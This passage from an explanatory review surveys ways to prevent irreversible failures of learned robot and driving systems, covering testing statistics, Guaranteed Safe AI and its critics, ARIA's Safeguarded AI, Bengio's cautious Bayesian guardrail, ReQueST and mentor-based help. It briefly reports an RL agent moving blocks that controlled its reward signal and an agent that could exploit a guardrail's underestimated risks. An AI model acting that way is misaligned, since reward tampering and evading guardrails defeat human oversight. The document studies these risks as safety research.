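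Waymo (2026) applies the same idea to driving, with a world model built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates both camera images and lidar data. One simulation starts from a recording of a real drive and continues with generated data as the car avoids a vehicle travelling the wrong way. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes simulations of rarer scenes, including tornadoes and an encounter with an elephant.

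Engineers can hardly collect such scenes on real roads, so generated ones are useful, but there are few real drives to compare them with. Realistic images don't guarantee realistic motion, because the video models in Li and colleagues' tests barely changed an object's motion when the prompt changed gravity or friction. A generated tornado can test whether the car's software recognizes the danger and decides to turn back. To find out whether the tyres would grip during the turn, engineers still need a physics simulator with measured friction values, or a wet test track.

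## Proposals to prevent catastrophes with a learned model

Developers usually make robots and cars safer by finding failures and fixing them. This does not work for catastrophes, which are failures that nobody can undo. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Training data usually contain few catastrophes or none, the agent cannot repeat one to learn from it, and even one may be unacceptable.

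### How many trials a rare failure needs

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. At one trial per minute, day and night, that is almost six years of testing. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

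In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a vehicle with that rate would pass the test 37% of the time, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is three per million miles. They also warn that the result applies only to the test conditions, and might stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around automated vehicles.

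The trials have to be run in the conditions in which the system will work. Suppose a delivery robot completes three million trips on dry pavements without a serious accident. In winter, 1% of its trips are on ice, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a serious accident. Its overall accident rate in winter is then one in 100,000, ten times the limit that the trials seemed to establish.

No learning algorithm can reliably prevent catastrophes by trial and error alone. Plaut and colleagues describe an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without more information, the agent cannot tell which is which until it is too late. Researchers have proposed getting that information from a formal model of the world, a broad set of hypotheses, people who judge simulated accidents, or a mentor.

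### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it violates the specification.

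The world model does not have to be learned. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator, like most world models in robotics, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's causal assumptions, and at level 4, a formal proof links the model to the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish physics simulators, whose conditions of validity can be stated, from learned simulators, which depend on their data and on how well they generalize.

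A simple formula shows how the guarantee depends on the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.9% over 1,000 steps. A robot that takes ten steps per second takes 864,000 in a day, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 42%. Testing whether ε is that small would again take about three million trials. On a road that has just frozen, a model of dry braking may be wrong at every braking step, so the formula guarantees almost nothing.

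### Objections to the world model, and the replies

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

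Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of a complex system well enough. Predicting how a new virus would affect a person might require a detailed model of the body, but a multi-year Google project mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach only replaces one problem with another, because developers now have to show that the world model matches reality.

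Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature or knowing every detail of the starting state. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that the outcomes it allows include everything that can really happen.

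For the braking car, a sound model might only bound the friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.9. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then between 23 m and 204 m, so the verifier rejects any plan that requires the car to stop within 40 m. Using bounds addresses the objection that a guarantee requires an exact model, but not Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because someone still has to show that the coefficient never falls below 0.1, which is impossible using only a log of dry-road driving.

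Another reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that an AI system can be a serious danger to humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a harmful plan needs accurate predictions along only one path that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every path that might lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can check a stated limit on friction more easily than an assumption hidden in a network's weights.

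Dickson accepts that formal models could give rough estimates of failure rates, but argues that these fall far short of the guarantees proposed. Ammann answers that a guarantee can be a proven upper limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of overheating, rather than a promise of zero risk. She also describes a weaker kind of guarantee, in which an estimate approaches a valid limit with more computation. At any given moment, the estimate may be too low because the search has missed a possible outcome, which could be the catastrophe itself.

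### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for the programme because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann now directs the programme. Her updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from specialized AI to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers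 as less likely than before.

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* webpage describes eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of widely used software and hardware. Ammann's thesis still includes physical systems such as power grids. But the programme is starting where Dickson's objection is weakest, because code describes software's behaviour far more completely than any model describes a road. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would not show that anyone can verify a learned model of the physical world.

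### A cautious Bayesian predictor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories of the world. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which reflects how plausible it is before any data. New observations raise the weight of theories that predicted them well and lower the weight of the others. Before each action, the guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

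To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among those kept at every moment. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the maximum the guardrail uses. The proof shows that evidence rarely counts strongly against the truth: the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

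Suppose a car's guardrail uses two theories. The first has a weight of 99% and predicts that the road always grips as it does when dry. The second has a weight of 1% and predicts the same grip except on freezing mornings, when the road is slippery. If the log contains no freezing mornings, both theories predict it equally well, so a longer log doesn't change their weights. On the first freezing morning, the proposed action is to brake late. The first theory predicts no harm, and the second predicts a certain crash. A guardrail that averages the theories calculates a 1% risk and might allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the second theory's prediction and blocks it.

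This is an important advantage over an ensemble trained on the same log, because the ensemble's members would all learn the first theory. The bound also covers changed dynamics, because a theory can describe a world whose behaviour changes over time. But it requires the true theory to have some prior weight. If no theory includes the effect of frost, no positive value of α satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data from fixed conditions, belief then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. Those theories fit the observed data best but may still be wrong about a danger absent from the data.

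### What caution cost in the bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the episode ended. A hidden list of ten binary numbers determined each arm's average payout, and the agent began by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists. Each test covered 10,000 episodes of up to 25 actions.

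With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For a δ of 5%, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is a cautious setting. A simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions had no explosions when its limit on risk was strict enough. The true list was always among the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment measured how much reward was lost to caution but did not test what happens when the true list is missing.

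The limit also applies to each action separately. With a limit of 10%, an agent could take 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, and the chance of at least one explosion would be 93%. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at that limit. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 25 actions would require a limit of about 0.04%.

A real system would have far more than 1,024 theories, too many to calculate all their weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights, but acknowledge that the estimates will contain errors. An agent could learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates, which is a form of model exploitation. Bengio and colleagues also have not yet established an upper limit on how often the guardrail would block harmless actions.

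### Showing people hypothetical accidents

ReQueST uses a world model to show people dangerous behaviour that has not happened. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it in a simulated arena seen through the agent's camera. The agent had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. In one version the agent could fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it had to avoid touching two blocks.

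Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained the world model on their recordings. The model then generated videos of possible behaviour. For each video, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and became negative near a hazard. The researchers used these curves to train a reward model, a network that scores each predicted image. They then searched for action sequences that the reward model scored very high or very low and collected curves for those videos too, which helps expose the reward model's mistakes. Drawing all the curves took only ten hours of work.

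In the version with the edge, training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard learning algorithm, and all of ReQueST's training falls were contractors' mistakes. Even in its best case, the standard algorithm fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. It then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. In the version with the blocks, ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because the standard algorithm learned to move the blocks that controlled its reward signal.

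The world model did not need to be trained on catastrophes, which is the most important result for preventing them. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and repeated the process, the agent's safety did not change significantly. The contractors could still mark the area near the edge as bad.

This works only if the danger can be seen coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where opening the gripper turns a safe state into an unsafe one almost instantly. They suggest training the model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalizes. They also acknowledge that contractors have to explore widely, and that some tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, would need experts to demonstrate the unusual manoeuvres.

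A person can judge only the future that the model generates. The braking car's dry-road model would generate a video of a safe stop, and a careful observer would approve it even if the real road was slippery. The arena tests varied colours and positions but kept the same physics. They included only 1,500 episodes for each version of the arena, so even a perfect record could only support a claim that the failure rate was below one in 500.

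### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current state. When the agent asks because a state is unfamiliar, it records the state and the mentor's action. Before taking an action, it finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took the same action. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks for help and copies the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its policy.

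The theorem compares the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state. As the number of steps grows, the average reward the agent loses per step relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The comparison includes all the reward lost to a catastrophe, because an agent that gets stuck in a bad state keeps losing reward while the mentor does not. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), covered only how to avoid catastrophe. The new result shows that the agent can also do its task well, without resets or prior knowledge of its environment.

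The guarantee improves extremely slowly when the state has many dimensions. Ignoring constants, the limit on the share of steps that need help is T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions of the state | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | 87% |

With ten dimensions, halving the share takes about four million times as many steps. The limit on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks at least as slowly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but expect that starting from recorded data could improve the limits considerably.

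The proof assumes local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from state s′ in another state s increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the two states, where L is a constant. It also assumes that the agent can measure these distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

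The braking car shows why this detector matters. Suppose the mentor showed the car when to brake at 20 m/s on a dry road. If the state contains only position and speed, the same situation on ice is at distance zero from the recorded one, so the car copies the mentor's late braking and crashes. Local generalization fails because the same recorded state now requires a different action. If the state included friction, the distance would be large and the car would ask the mentor for help. The theorem therefore handles changed inputs well, but it handles changed dynamics only if the state includes information about the change. Ensemble disagreement could not replace the perfect detector, since it can miss a slippery floor.

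The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. A car at 20 m/s covers half of its 40 m in one second, so a human driver who needs a second to take over may be too late. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to detect and avoid states they could not leave by themselves, and to ask for help if they entered one. This needed less data and less human help than existing methods. It suits a robot that has pushed an object off a table, because a person can put the object back, but it does not prevent catastrophes, because the agent asks for help only after the harm is done.

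### Safeguards that do not use the learned model

Physical limits, simple fallbacks and reversible actions can keep working when a learned model is wrong. They still rely on assumptions, but engineers can base those assumptions on the worst conditions they expect.

A speed limiter is the simplest example. If a car can see 40 m ahead and friction is at least 0.1, it can stop in time from any speed up to

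v = √(2 × 0.1 × 9.81 × 40) = 8.9 m/s

or 32 km/h, if it brakes at once. The limit does not depend on whether any network recognizes ice. The cost is that a 10 km journey takes 19 minutes instead of the 8 minutes it takes at 72 km/h, even on the many days when the road is dry.

A verified fallback can be less restrictive. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simple, conservative controller serves as a backup. A verifier checks that the backup could still recover after the next two or so steps, and gives it control if it couldn't. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

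A car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m in two time steps of 0.1 s. If the simple controller assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3, it needs another 68 m to stop the car, so it has to take over when an obstacle is 72 m away. A check based on the dry-road model would wait until the obstacle was about 30 m away. Assuming the lower friction means that the simple controller interrupts the advanced one about 42 m earlier on every road, and that the car needs sensors with a range of at least 72 m. The protection is lost if the designer uses the learned dry-road model to decide whether the simple controller can recover.

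Fixed rules can also do harm, as the simpler shield did in Kwon and colleagues' diabetes tests. Engineers may switch off a fallback that behaves erratically, as Uber did with its test car's emergency braking.

Reversible actions reduce the harm of an error instead of its probability. A robot that slides a porcelain cup along a table can correct a bad movement, whereas one that carries the cup high above a stone floor may break it before it can make a correction. Reversible mistakes also provide training data. However, the robot works more slowly and cannot do some tasks at all, and someone has to judge correctly which actions are reversible. If a learned model makes that judgement, its errors can again lead to irreversible harm.

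Combining safeguards can also make testing feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². If a learned filter misses one dangerous situation in 1,000 and a mechanical limiter independently fails in one in 1,000, together they would let through one in a million. Engineers could support each component's rate with about 3,000 trials in dangerous situations, instead of testing the whole system three million times.

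The calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Two filters trained on the same log would probably miss the same hazards. A speed limiter does not share the filter's training data, so independent failures are more plausible. But if the limiter's designer assumed a friction coefficient of at least 0.1, a road with a lower coefficient could cause both to fail at once.
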